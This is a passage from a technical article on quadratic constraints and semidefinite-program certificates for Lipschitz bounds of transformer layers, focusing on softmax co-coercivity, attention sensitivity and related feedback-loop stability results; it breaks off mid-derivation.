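# Quadratic constraints for attention, softmax and normalization layers

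## What a quadratic constraint is and what a transformer block contains

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that proves properties of a system when one part is hard to model exactly. An engineer separates that part (a valve that saturates, an unknown delay, a neural network) from the rest of the system, which is linear, and replaces it with an inequality that that part's inputs and outputs always satisfy. Any property that follows from the linear part and the inequality together also holds for the real system. The inequality is usually quadratic because efficient algorithms exist for combining quadratic inequalities.

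A transformer is the neural network architecture behind current large language models. Most of its arithmetic is linear and only a few operations are not, so it is natural to divide it the same way, into linear and nonlinear parts. A successful proof would bound how much the output can change when the input changes, or show that a feedback loop containing the network is stable. Whether such a proof is possible depends on which inequalities the nonlinear operations satisfy.

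### Quadratic constraints and their multipliers

Let $M$ be a symmetric matrix with blocks $M_{11}$ and $M_{22}$ on the diagonal and $M_{12}$ in the upper right. A function $F$ from vectors to vectors satisfies the quadratic constraint with matrix $M$ if

$$v^{\top}M_{11}\,v+2\,v^{\top}M_{12}\,F(v)+F(v)^{\top}M_{22}\,F(v)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every } v .$$

The matrix $M$ is called the multiplier. One simple choice has $\gamma^2 I$ in the upper left block, $-I$ in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then becomes $\|F(v)\|\le\gamma\|v\|$, so the gain of $F$, its largest ratio of output size to input size, is at most $\gamma$.

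An incremental quadratic constraint has the same form, with the difference of two inputs in place of $v$ and the difference of their outputs in place of $F(v)$. The multiplier above then bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. A function can have a finite gain but no Lipschitz constant. For example, $x\sin x$ has gain 1 because $|x\sin x| \le |x|$, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its slope is unbounded.

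For a scalar function $\varphi$, control theorists use two standard descriptions. A sector bound $[\alpha,\beta]$ places the graph between the lines $\alpha v$ and $\beta v$ through the origin. A slope restriction to $[\alpha,\beta]$ is stronger and places the slope of every chord between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Written as a product, the slope restriction is $(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v-\Delta\varphi)\ge 0$, an incremental quadratic constraint with multiplier

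$$\begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta\\ \alpha+\beta & -2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The ReLU, $\max(0,v)$, has slopes between 0 and 1, and so has the hyperbolic tangent.

Replacing a function with a quadratic constraint loses information, since many functions satisfy the same constraint. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. They found that the flipped ReLU, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, is the only other function that satisfies them all. A quadratic form takes the same value at a vector and at its negative, so no set of multipliers can distinguish the two functions. Practical programs use far fewer constraints, so they admit far more functions.

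Constraints combine by addition. Suppose that $q_1(z)\ge 0,\dots,q_m(z)\ge 0$ hold for every $z$ the system can produce, and that the goal is to prove $q_0(z)\ge 0$. It is enough to find nonnegative numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ for which

$$q_0(z)-\lambda_1q_1(z)-\dots-\lambda_mq_m(z)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for all } z,$$

including every $z$ that the system never produces. This step is the S-procedure. For quadratic $q_i$ the condition requires a symmetric matrix, with entries linear in the $\lambda_i$, to have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the weights is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global optimum. The reverse implication can fail: with several constraints, the goal may be true although no weights prove it.

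### Systems with memory

When the awkward component has memory, a constraint at each instant is too crude, and the inequality has to hold over the whole history of the signals. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, gave this idea its general form. A component $\Delta$ satisfies the integral quadratic constraint (IQC) with multiplier $\Pi$ if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\begin{bmatrix}\hat v(j\omega)\\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega)\end{bmatrix}^{*}\Pi(j\omega)\begin{bmatrix}\hat v(j\omega)\\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega)\end{bmatrix}d\omega\;\ge\;0$$

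for every input $v$ of finite energy, where hats denote Fourier transforms and the star the conjugate transpose. The multiplier can now vary with the frequency $\omega$.

Their stability theorem concerns a feedback interconnection of $\Delta$ with a stable linear system $G$. It assumes that the loop's equations have a proper solution for every scaled-down component $\tau\Delta$ with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and that each $\tau\Delta$ satisfies the IQC. Number the blocks of $\Pi$ like those of $M$. If $G$ satisfies the opposite inequality strictly, with one $\epsilon>0$ for all frequencies,

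$$G^{*}\Pi_{11}G+G^{*}\Pi_{12}+\Pi_{12}^{*}G+\Pi_{22}\;\le\;-\epsilon I\qquad\text{at every }\omega ,$$

the loop is stable. The proof starts at $\tau=0$, where there is no feedback, and raises $\tau$ in steps. The two opposed inequalities supply a single bound on the loop's response that is good for every $\tau$, so the steps need not shrink and $\tau$ reaches 1. A classical result, the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, converts the condition on all frequencies into one matrix inequality, and the search for $\Pi$ becomes a semidefinite program again.

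The range of loop gains for which the theorem can prove stability depends heavily on which multipliers are available. Megretski and Rantzer introduce the method with a third-order linear system in a loop with a saturation, which passes signals between $-1$ and $1$ unchanged and clips the rest. With only the sector multiplier for $[0,1]$, the theorem proves stability for loop gains $k$ up to about 8.12. Adding Popov's family of multipliers raises the limit to about 8.90. Zames and Falb's multipliers, which are valid because the saturation is monotone and odd, prove stability for every positive $k$, so the two lower limits came from the choice of multipliers rather than from any instability in the loop. Megretski and Rantzer note that when no nonnegative combination of the available constraints proves stability, some bounded component satisfies all of them and destabilizes the loop, though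 it need not be the component the engineer has.

### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to feedforward networks under the name LipSDP. They wanted to certify that small perturbations cannot change a classifier's answer and to prove the stability of control loops that contain a network. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so they sought a good upper bound.

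Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W^1\phi(W^0x+b^0)+b^1$, where $\phi$ applies a scalar function with slopes in $[0,1]$ to each coordinate. Feed it two inputs that differ by $\delta$, and let $h$ be the resulting difference in the hidden layer's outputs. The biases cancel, so the inputs to $\phi$ differ by $W^0\delta$ and the outputs of the network by $W^1h$. Neuron $i$ contributes the inequality $h_i\big((W^0\delta)_i-h_i\big)\ge 0$. Give it a weight $2t_i\ge 0$, collect the $t_i$ in a diagonal matrix $T$, and the S-procedure asks for

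$$\rho\|\delta\|^2-\|W^1h\|^2-2h^{\top}T(W^0\delta-h)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for all }\delta,h,$$

which in matrix form is

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I & W^{0\top}T\\ TW^0 & -2T+W^{1\top}W^1\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. If $\rho$ and $T$ satisfy the condition, then $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt\rho$. Both appear linearly in the condition, so minimizing $\rho$ is a semidefinite program. For deeper networks, the same construction stacks all hidden layers into one large matrix.

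Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on networks with five hidden layers that they had trained to classify handwritten digits. With one weight per neuron, it gave tighter bounds than the two competing methods they tried. But LipSDP is slow on large networks, taking about 735 seconds for a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. They handled a network of 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which loses some accuracy. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) later split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy.

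### A worked example with two neurons

Let $f(x)=\varphi(x)-\varphi(x+b)$, where $x$ is a number and $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and 1. In the notation above, $W^0=(1,1)^{\top}$ and $W^1=(1,-1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so the usual quick bound, the product of the layers' norms, is 2.

The semidefinite program gives 1. Write $d$ for the input change and $p$ and $q$ for the output changes of the two neurons. With both weights $t_i$ equal to 1, the certificate fits on one line:

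$$d^2-(p-q)^2\;=\;(d-p-q)^2+2p(d-p)+2q(d-q)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The square is nonnegative, and the other two terms are the slope restrictions of the two neurons. No smaller constant is possible if the two slopes can vary independently between 0 and 1, because one may be 1 while the other is 0. This happens with ReLU when $b=1$ and $x$ is between $-1$ and 0. At $b=0$, $f$ is zero everywhere, but the certificate still gives 1 because the biases dropped out at the start.

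The product of norms does not account for the fact that $p$ and $q$ have the same sign and partly cancel. Because both weights are equal here, the certificate needs only the sum of the two inequalities, $h^{\top}(W^0\delta-h)\ge0$, a property of the whole layer called co-coercivity. The sum is no longer enough when one neuron is rescaled, as in $f(x)=\tfrac1{10}\varphi(10x)-\varphi(x+b)$, whose slope also lies between $-1$ and 1. The product of norms is now 10.1 and the best certificate with a single common weight is 5.05, but with separate weights, $t_1=1/100$ and $t_2=1$, the program returns 1 again. Separate weights are valid because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, so each neuron satisfies its own inequality regardless of the other. The accuracy of LipSDP depends on this assumption, and functions that mix their coordinates need other constraints.

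Fazlyab and colleagues also allowed weights that couple pairs of neurons, arguing that all neurons apply the same $\varphi$. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) points out that the lemma behind this step is incorrect and that $T$ has to be diagonal. In the two-neuron example, both neurons receive the same change $d$, so the coupling inequality would require $(d-d)(p-q)-(p-q)^2\ge0$, which forces the output changes $p$ and $q$ to be equal. But the neurons sit at different points of the curve, so $p$ and $q$ can differ. With this inequality, the program would drive the certified Lipschitz constant to 0 for a function that is not constant. The bounds that Fazlyab and colleagues computed with coupled neurons are therefore not certificates, but those with one weight per neuron remain valid.

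### The equations of a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. A transformer passes these vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ through a stack of blocks, where $n$ is the context length. The equations below describe a common layout, "pre-norm", in which normalization comes before each of the block's two parts. They use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a fixed root-mean-square size. Layer normalization, an older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling.

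$$u_i=g\odot\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\|x_i\|^2/d+\epsilon}}$$

Here $g$ is a learned vector, $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attention follows, in the form that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give for a whole sequence and that for one token $i$ comes to

$$q_i=W_Qu_i,\quad k_j=W_Ku_j,\quad v_j=W_Vu_j,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d_K}},$$

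$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j .$$

The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_K$ is the length of a key. The number $s_{ij}$ is an attention logit. The softmax turns the logits of one query into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are nonnegative and sum to one, and $o_i$ is the average of the values under those weights. In a model that generates text, the sums run only over token $i$ and the tokens before it. A block runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then joins their outputs, multiplies by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the block's input:

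$$y_i=x_i+W_O\,[\,o_i^{(1)};\dots;o_i^{(h)}\,].$$

The second part of the block is a gated feedforward layer, which treats each token on its own. With $w_i$ for the normalized $y_i$,

$$z_i=y_i+W_D\big(\phi(W_Gw_i)\odot W_Uw_i\big),$$

and $z_i$ goes on to the next block. The function $\phi$ is often the swish, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, applied coordinate by coordinate.

| Operation | Linear? | Each coordinate separately? | Reason |
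|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | no | no | divides by the size of the whole vector |
| Multiplication by $W_Q,W_K,W_V,W_O,W_G,W_U,W_D$ | yes | – | fixed matrices |
| Attention logit | no | no | product of two vectors that both depend on the input |
| Softmax | no | no | every weight depends on every logit |
| Weighted average | no | no | weights and values both depend on the input |
| Residual addition | yes | – | sum |
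| Activation $\phi$ | no | yes | one input per output |
| Gate product | no | no | two inputs per output |

Only the activation fits LipSDP, and it needs a small adjustment. Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of the swish at about 1.1, and its slope falls to about $-0.1$, outside the range that Fazlyab and colleagues allowed. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) states the constraint for any real $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which covers the swish. The other five nonlinear operations are three products and two divisions, each by a quantity that depends on many coordinates.

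### Three questions for each component

If a component has a finite gain, the size of its output is at most a fixed multiple of the size of its input. The simplest stability arguments for a feedback loop require this bound.

A layer with finite gain may still have no global Lipschitz constant, as $x\sin x$ showed. Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but a layer without one may still satisfy a local constraint. For example, Shah and Cortés define incremental constraints that need to hold only for pairs of inputs from specified sets. A certificate built on such a constraint holds as long as the inputs provably stay in those sets.

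Two components with the same Lipschitz constant can differ in which multipliers they allow, and this difference determines how much a semidefinite program can improve on the product of the constants. In the rescaled two-neuron example, a single common weight reduced the bound from 10.1 to 5.05, and a separate weight for each neuron reduced it to 1.

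## Softmax

Each softmax output depends on every logit, so the neuron-by-neuron inequalities of LipSDP do not apply to softmax. It still satisfies an incremental quadratic constraint for all inputs, with a constant that does not depend on the number of logits. The proof uses the fact that softmax is the gradient of a convex function.

### The gradient of log-sum-exp

For logits $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ and a temperature $\tau>0$, define

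$$\sigma_\tau(s)_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}},\qquad L_\tau(s)=\tau\log\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}.$$

The function $L_\tau$ is log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum: its value lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\tau\log n$. Its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is exactly $\sigma_\tau(s)_i$. Differentiating again gives the Jacobian of softmax, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. With $p=\sigma_\tau(s)$, it is

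$$J=\frac1\tau\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big).$$

To bound its eigenvalues, take any direction $v$ and compute

$$\tau\,v^{\top}Jv=\sum_i p_iv_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_iv_i\Big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the variance of a random number that equals $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. A variance is never negative, so $J$ has no negative eigenvalues and $L_\tau$ is convex. A variance is also at most a quarter of the squared distance between the largest and smallest values. Any two coordinates $a$ and $b$ of $v$ satisfy $(a-b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2)\le 2\|v\|^2$, so the variance is at most $\|v\|^2/2$. The eigenvalues of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ therefore lie between 0 and 1/2. Zero is always an eigenvalue because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

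### The constraint in matrix form

Let the logits change by $\Delta s$ and the outputs by $\Delta\sigma$. Integrating the Jacobian along the straight line between the two inputs gives $\Delta\sigma=H\Delta s$, where $H$ is the average of the Jacobians on that line. Each of them is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and $1/(2\tau)$, so $H$ is too. For such a matrix, $H^2\preceq \frac{1}{2\tau}H$, and hence

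$$\|\Delta\sigma\|^2=\Delta s^{\top}H^2\Delta s\;\le\;\frac1{2\tau}\,\Delta s^{\top}H\Delta s=\frac1{2\tau}\langle\Delta\sigma,\Delta s\rangle .$$

Softmax is thus co-coercive with constant $2\tau$, that is, $\langle\Delta\sigma,\Delta s\rangle\ge 2\tau\|\Delta\sigma\|^2$. As a matrix constraint this reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta s\\ \Delta\sigma\end{bmatrix}^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}0&I\\ I&-4\tau I\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta s\\ \Delta\sigma\end{bmatrix}\ge 0 .$$

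This constraint has the form of a slope restriction to $[0,1/(2\tau)]$, but for vectors instead of scalars. An optimizer can multiply it by one nonnegative weight for the whole layer, but using a separate weight for each logit would need its own proof.

A two-logit example shows how tight the inequality is. At temperature 1, moving the logits from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ moves the output from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.731,0.269)$, a change of $\pm0.231$. The inner product $\langle\Delta\sigma,\Delta s\rangle$ is 0.231, and $2\|\Delta\sigma\|^2$ is 0.214. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 for smaller steps from the same point.

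Co-coercivity implies the Lipschitz bound but is stronger. The map $s\mapsto -s/2$ also has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but co-coercivity rules it out because its output moves opposite to its input, which makes the inner product of the two changes negative. Co-coercivity also accounts for the direction that softmax ignores, a common shift of all inputs. The moves $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ differ only by such a shift, so from $(0,0)$ they produce the same $\Delta\sigma$ and the same inner product, but the ratio of output change to input change is 0.327 for the first and 0.462 for the second.

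Lowering the temperature $\tau$ weakens the constraint proportionally. At $\tau=0.1$, the Lipschitz constant is 5 and the co-coercivity constant is 0.2. As $\tau$ approaches zero, softmax approaches the function that puts all weight on the largest logit. This function jumps where the largest logits tie, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### From 1 to 1/2

The argument through log-sum-exp comes from *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017), but the constants there are weaker by a factor of two. Gao and Pavel dropped the square of the mean from the variance formula and bounded each $p_i$ by 1, which gives $v^{\top}Jv\le\|v\|^2/\tau$ and so a Lipschitz constant of $1/\tau$. By the Baillon–Haddad theorem, a convex function's gradient with Lipschitz constant $\ell$ is co-coercive with constant $1/\ell$, so their co-coercivity constant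 is $\tau$. Using it in the numerical example above would reduce the right-hand side from 0.214 to 0.107.

Many later papers adopted the constant 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, lists nine of them, including Gao and Pavel's, and one paper that claimed 1/4. The largest possible derivative of one weight with respect to its own logit, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is 1/4. This cannot bound the change in the whole vector, because the other weights change too. Between the logits $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, for example, the ratio of output change to input change is already 0.462.

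Nair proved the bound 1/2 at temperature 1 for every $\ell_r$ norm with $r\ge1$, where $\|v\|_r=(\sum_i|v_i|^r)^{1/r}$. The absolute values in row $i$ of the softmax Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ add up to $p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j=2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/2. The largest such row sum is the matrix's norm for $r=\infty$. Because the matrix is symmetric, its columns have the same sums, and the largest of these is its norm for $r=1$. An interpolation inequality then gives the same bound for every $r$ in between. Nair credits Yudin and colleagues (2025) with the earlier upper bound for the Euclidean norm, but not with a proof that it is tight.

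The Lipschitz constant 1/2 cannot be made smaller for any $r$. For $r=1$ and $r=\infty$, the norm of the Jacobian equals 1/2 whenever one weight is 1/2, for example at the logits $(\ln(n-1),0,\dots,0)$. For $1<r<\infty$ and more than two logits, the norm approaches 1/2 as two weights tend to 1/2 and the rest tend to zero, but it never reaches 1/2 because softmax weights are never exactly zero.

Nair also looked for the worst case in trained models by adding small random perturbations to attention logits from GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and recording the largest ratio of output change to input change. On prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning, the maximum was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, so real attention logits can nearly reach the worst case. But a single attention row can set the maximum, so these figures don't show how sensitive a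 typical row is.

### When many logits move at once

The Euclidean bound becomes weak when a perturbation affects many logits in a long context. If each of 1,000 logits moves by at most 0.1, the Euclidean norm of $\Delta s$ can be as large as 3.16, and the Lipschitz constant 1/2 then bounds the output change by 1.58. This bound is vacuous because two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart.

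Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved a bound that avoids this growth. Write $\mathrm{range}(v)$ for the largest coordinate of $v$ minus the smallest. At temperature 1,

$$\|\Delta\sigma\|_1\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(\Delta s).$$

Applying the softmax Jacobian to a direction $u$ gives a vector whose $i$-th coordinate is $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$, where $\bar u=\sum_l p_lu_l$ is the mean of $u$ under the attention weights. The absolute values of these coordinates sum to the mean absolute deviation of $u$ under those weights, which is at most half the range of $u$. Integrating along the line between the two inputs shows that the total change in the weights is at most half the range of the change in the logits. In the example with 1,000 logits, that range is at most 0.2, so the weights change by at most 0.1 in total, for any context length.

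The bound also limits how much the output of an attention head can change when the values are fixed. The changes in the weights sum to zero, so a total weight of $\tfrac12\|\Delta\sigma\|_1$ shifts from some values to others. If no two values are more than $D$ apart, the output changes by at most $\tfrac14 D\,\mathrm{range}(\Delta s)$.

Exact bounds on softmax are also easy to compute when each logit varies in its own known interval. A token's weight is smallest when its logit is at the lower end of its interval and all other logits are at their upper ends, and largest in the opposite case. For fixed scalar values, Ataei describes how to compute the largest possible weighted average by sorting the tokens by value. At the maximum, the tokens with the highest values have their logits at the upper ends and the others at the lower ends, so a program needs to compare only $n+1$ candidates. Ataei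 attributes the difficulty of certifying attention to the product of queries and keys that produces the logits.

### Concentrated attention can still be sensitive

The constants so far hold for the worst possible attention weights. The softmax in a trained model may be less sensitive, since training concentrates attention on a few tokens and a softmax with all its weight on one token barely reacts to changes in its input. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives an exact formula for the sensitivity at given weights and measures this sensitivity during training.

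Emadi measures the input by its largest change in any one logit and the output by the sum of absolute changes in the weights. In these norms the Jacobian has norm exactly $\theta(p)/\tau$, with

$$\theta(p)=4\max_{S}\;p(S)\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the tokens and $p(S)$ is the total weight on $S$. The formula follows from the mean absolute deviation above. That deviation is a convex function of the direction $u$, so over all directions with entries between $-1$ and $1$ it is largest at one whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. If $u$ is $+1$ on $S$ and $-1$ elsewhere, its mean is $2p(S)-1$, and the mean absolute deviation comes to $4p(S)(1-p(S))$.

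$\theta$ is 1 when some group of tokens has exactly half the weight, and it approaches 0 only when one token has nearly all of it. Moderate concentration hardly lowers $\theta$. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 can be split into two groups that each sum to $0.4+0.1=0.5$, so $\theta=1$. If the largest weight is $p_{\max}$, then $\theta\ge 1-p_{\max}^2$. If $p_{\max}$ is at least 1/2, then $\theta=4p_{\max}(1-p_{\max})$.

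The value of $\theta$ is not comparable with the Euclidean constant, and the two can differ enormously at the same weights:

| Attention weights, temperature 1 | Euclidean norm of the Jacobian | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on each of 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.001 on each of 100 others | 0.091 | 0.36 |
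| nearly all on one token | near 0 | near 0 |

With uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, changing one logit has almost no effect, but raising half of the logits and lowering the other half shifts a lot of weight. $\theta$ measures the effect of such coordinated changes.

Emadi trained three GPT-2-style models of 774 million parameters, with normalization before each sublayer, and sampled attention rows from the first, middle and last layers at intervals during training. Finding the best subset $S$ is a hard combinatorial problem for long rows, so Emadi used a greedy search, which gives a lower bound on $\theta$. Attention became much more concentrated during training, with the average largest weight rising from 0.010 to 0.174 and the entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, falling from 0.987 to 0.726. Yet the median lower bound on $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at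 every checkpoint, so at least half of the sampled rows remained almost as sensitive as softmax can be.

The lower bound was smaller for a minority of rows. In the middle layer, its 5th percentile fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run, and the largest weights in those rows approached 0.9. A bound computed from the actual weights could improve substantially on the global one for such rows, but would gain almost nothing for most rows in these norms. The runs covered only 131 million tokens of early training, so a fully trained model may have a larger share of rows that one token dominates.

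### Attention over a fixed memory

One form of attention inherits the whole constraint. Store $n$ vectors $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as the rows of a matrix $A$ and use them as both keys and values. With $\beta=1/\tau$ and $\sigma$ for the softmax at temperature 1, a query $x$ returns

$$F(x)=A^{\top}\sigma(\beta Ax),$$

an average of the stored vectors that favours those with a large inner product with $x$. Modern Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory, retrieve stored patterns this way.

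By the chain rule, $F$ is the gradient of $\beta^{-1}\log\sum_j e^{\beta a_j^{\top}x}$, which is log-sum-exp applied to a linear function of $x$ and so convex. Its Jacobian is $\beta A^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})A$, a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and $\beta\|A\|^2/2$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of $A$. The argument used for softmax then gives

$$\langle\Delta F,\Delta x\rangle\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\beta\|A\|^2}\,\|\Delta F\|^2 .$$

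The norm $\|A\|$ can grow with the number of stored vectors, even when they are all short. The variance argument gives a second bound that does not depend on this number. For any unit vector $u$, the Jacobian's quadratic form $u^\top J u$ equals $\beta$ times the variance of the stored vectors along $u$, which is at most $\beta D^2/4$ if no two stored vectors are more than $D$ apart. If the stored vectors have unit length, $D$ is at most 2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $\beta$.

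The simplest example stores the two numbers $1$ and $-1$. Then $F(x)=\tanh(\beta x)$, whose steepest slope is $\beta$, and both bounds are exact. If the output is repeatedly fed back as the next query, a Lipschitz constant below 1 brings any two starting points closer together at each step, so all of them converge to a single point and the network cannot retrieve different patterns. This happens for $\beta<1$, where every start converges to 0, the average of the two patterns. For $\beta=2$, a positive start converges to about 0.96 and a negative one to about $-0.96$, so the network retrieves the nearer pattern.

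Co-coercivity depends on the keys and values being equal. If the keys are still $1$ and $-1$ but their values are swapped, the output is $-\tanh(\beta x)$, which decreases as $x$ increases. With a key matrix $K$ and a different value matrix $V$, the Jacobian $\beta V^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})K$ is generally not symmetric, and only the Lipschitz bound $\beta\|V\|\|K\|/2$ still holds. This bound also requires fixed keys and values, but in a transformer they change with the input.

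### Softmax in the feedback loops of game learning

Control theorists have proved the stability of feedback loops that contain a softmax. In their models, each player learns a game by keeping a score $z_i for each action $i$. The scores follow the payoffs $u$ with a lag, $\dot z=\gamma(u-z)$, where $\gamma>0$ is the learning rate. The player chooses actions with probabilities $x=\sigma_\tau(z)$. The payoffs depend on the probabilities of all players, $u=U(x)$, which closes the loop.

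Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, analysed this loop with passivity, the property that a system cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. As stored energy at scores $z$ they took the gap between log-sum-exp and its tangent plane at an equilibrium $z^\star$,

$$V(z)=L_\tau(z)-L_\tau(z^\star)-\sigma_\tau(z^\star)^{\top}(z-z^\star),$$

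summed over the players. Convexity makes $V$ nonnegative, and its gradient is $x-x^\star$. At equilibrium $u^\star=z^\star$, so if softmax is co-coercive with constant $c$,

$$\dot V=\gamma(x-x^\star)^{\top}\big[(u-u^\star)-(z-z^\star)\big]\;\le\;\gamma(x-x^\star)^{\top}(u-u^\star)-\gamma c\|x-x^\star\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the energy the game supplies, and the second is the energy softmax dissipates. In two-player zero-sum games and some others, the first term is never positive, so the learning process converges at every temperature if the equilibria are isolated and finite in number. It converges to an equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player also receives a bonus for randomizing, proportional to $\tau$. In other games the first term can be as large as $\gamma\mu\|x-x^\star\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$, and the dissipation has to exceed it. Gao and Pavel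 used $c=\tau$ and obtained convergence for $\tau>\mu$. With the sharper constant $c=2\tau$, their proof works for $\tau>\mu/2$.

The new threshold cannot be lowered in general. Take two players with two actions each, who both earn $\mu$ if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the differences between each player's two scores, then

$$\dot w_1=\gamma\big(\mu\tanh\tfrac{w_2}{2\tau}-w_1\big),\qquad \dot w_2=\gamma\big(\mu\tanh\tfrac{w_1}{2\tau}-w_2\big).$$

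A small common deviation grows at the rate $\gamma(\mu/(2\tau)-1)$, so the equilibrium at which both players choose at random is stable for $\tau>\mu/2$ and unstable for $\tau<\mu/2$. This threshold is exactly the limit obtained from the sharper constant. However, a high temperature pushes the equilibrium towards uniform play and away from the equilibria of the original game.

An argument that uses only the Lipschitz constant of softmax proves less than the passivity argument. Nair considers a zero-sum game with payoff matrix $A$ in which the players respond to each other in turn, $y_{k+1}=\sigma_\tau(A^{\top}\sigma_\tau(-Ay_k))$. Each softmax has Lipschitz constant $1/(2\tau)$ in the Euclidean norm, so one step is a contraction if $\tau>\|A\|/2$. With the older constant, $1/\tau$, the condition would be $\tau>\|A\|$. The passivity proof applies to the continuous-time learning rule instead,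 but in zero-sum games it needs no such condition because it uses the sign of the inner product as well as the size of the change.

*Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) treats a family of learning rules as a linear filter followed by softmax. If the filter is a pure integrator, $\dot z=u$, the result is the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. Regret is the reward from playing one fixed strategy $\bar x$ throughout, minus the reward the learner earned. At temperature 1, the proof that regret stays bounded again uses log-sum-exp. The quantity $L_1(z)-\bar x^{\top}z$ is never negative and decreases at the same rate as regret accumulates. It equals $\log n$ when the scores start at zero, so regret can then never exceed $\log n$.

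Bounded regret does not determine how much reward a learner gets, so Abdelraouf and Shamma compare learning rules under identical payoffs. If a second learner could add the current payoff $u$ to its accumulated score, the two learners' scores would differ by $u$, and the second learner's extra reward at each instant would be $u^{\top}Hu$, where $H$ is an average of softmax Jacobians. This is never negative, so the second learner gets at least as much reward under every payoff history. A real learner cannot know the current payoff in advance, but Abdelraouf and Shamma prove, by solving an optimal control problem, that the second learner still gets at least as much reward when it instead adds a filtered estimate based on past payoffs. The comparison does not cover games in which opponents respond differently to each learner, because both learners receive the same payoffs.

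## Multipliers for functions that mix their coordinates

Much of LipSDP's accuracy comes from using a separate weight for each neuron. Separate weights cannot be used for softmax, because a logit can rise while its own output falls.

### Why softmax gets a single weight

At temperature 1, moving the logits from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ changes the outputs from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.269,0.731)$, so the first logit rises by 1 while its output falls by 0.231. A constraint on the first coordinate alone would require $\Delta\sigma_1(\Delta s_1-2\Delta\sigma_1)\ge0$, but the left-hand side is $-0.338$. A different slope limit would not help, because the two changes have opposite signs. The second coordinate contributes 0.355, which makes the sum slightly positive, as co-coercivity requires. If an optimizer made the first weight 6% larger than the second, the weighted sum would be negative and the optimizer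 would be relying on a false inequality.

Other moves rule out even smaller differences between the weights. Suppose coordinate $i$ has the weight $t_i\ge0$, so that the constraint is

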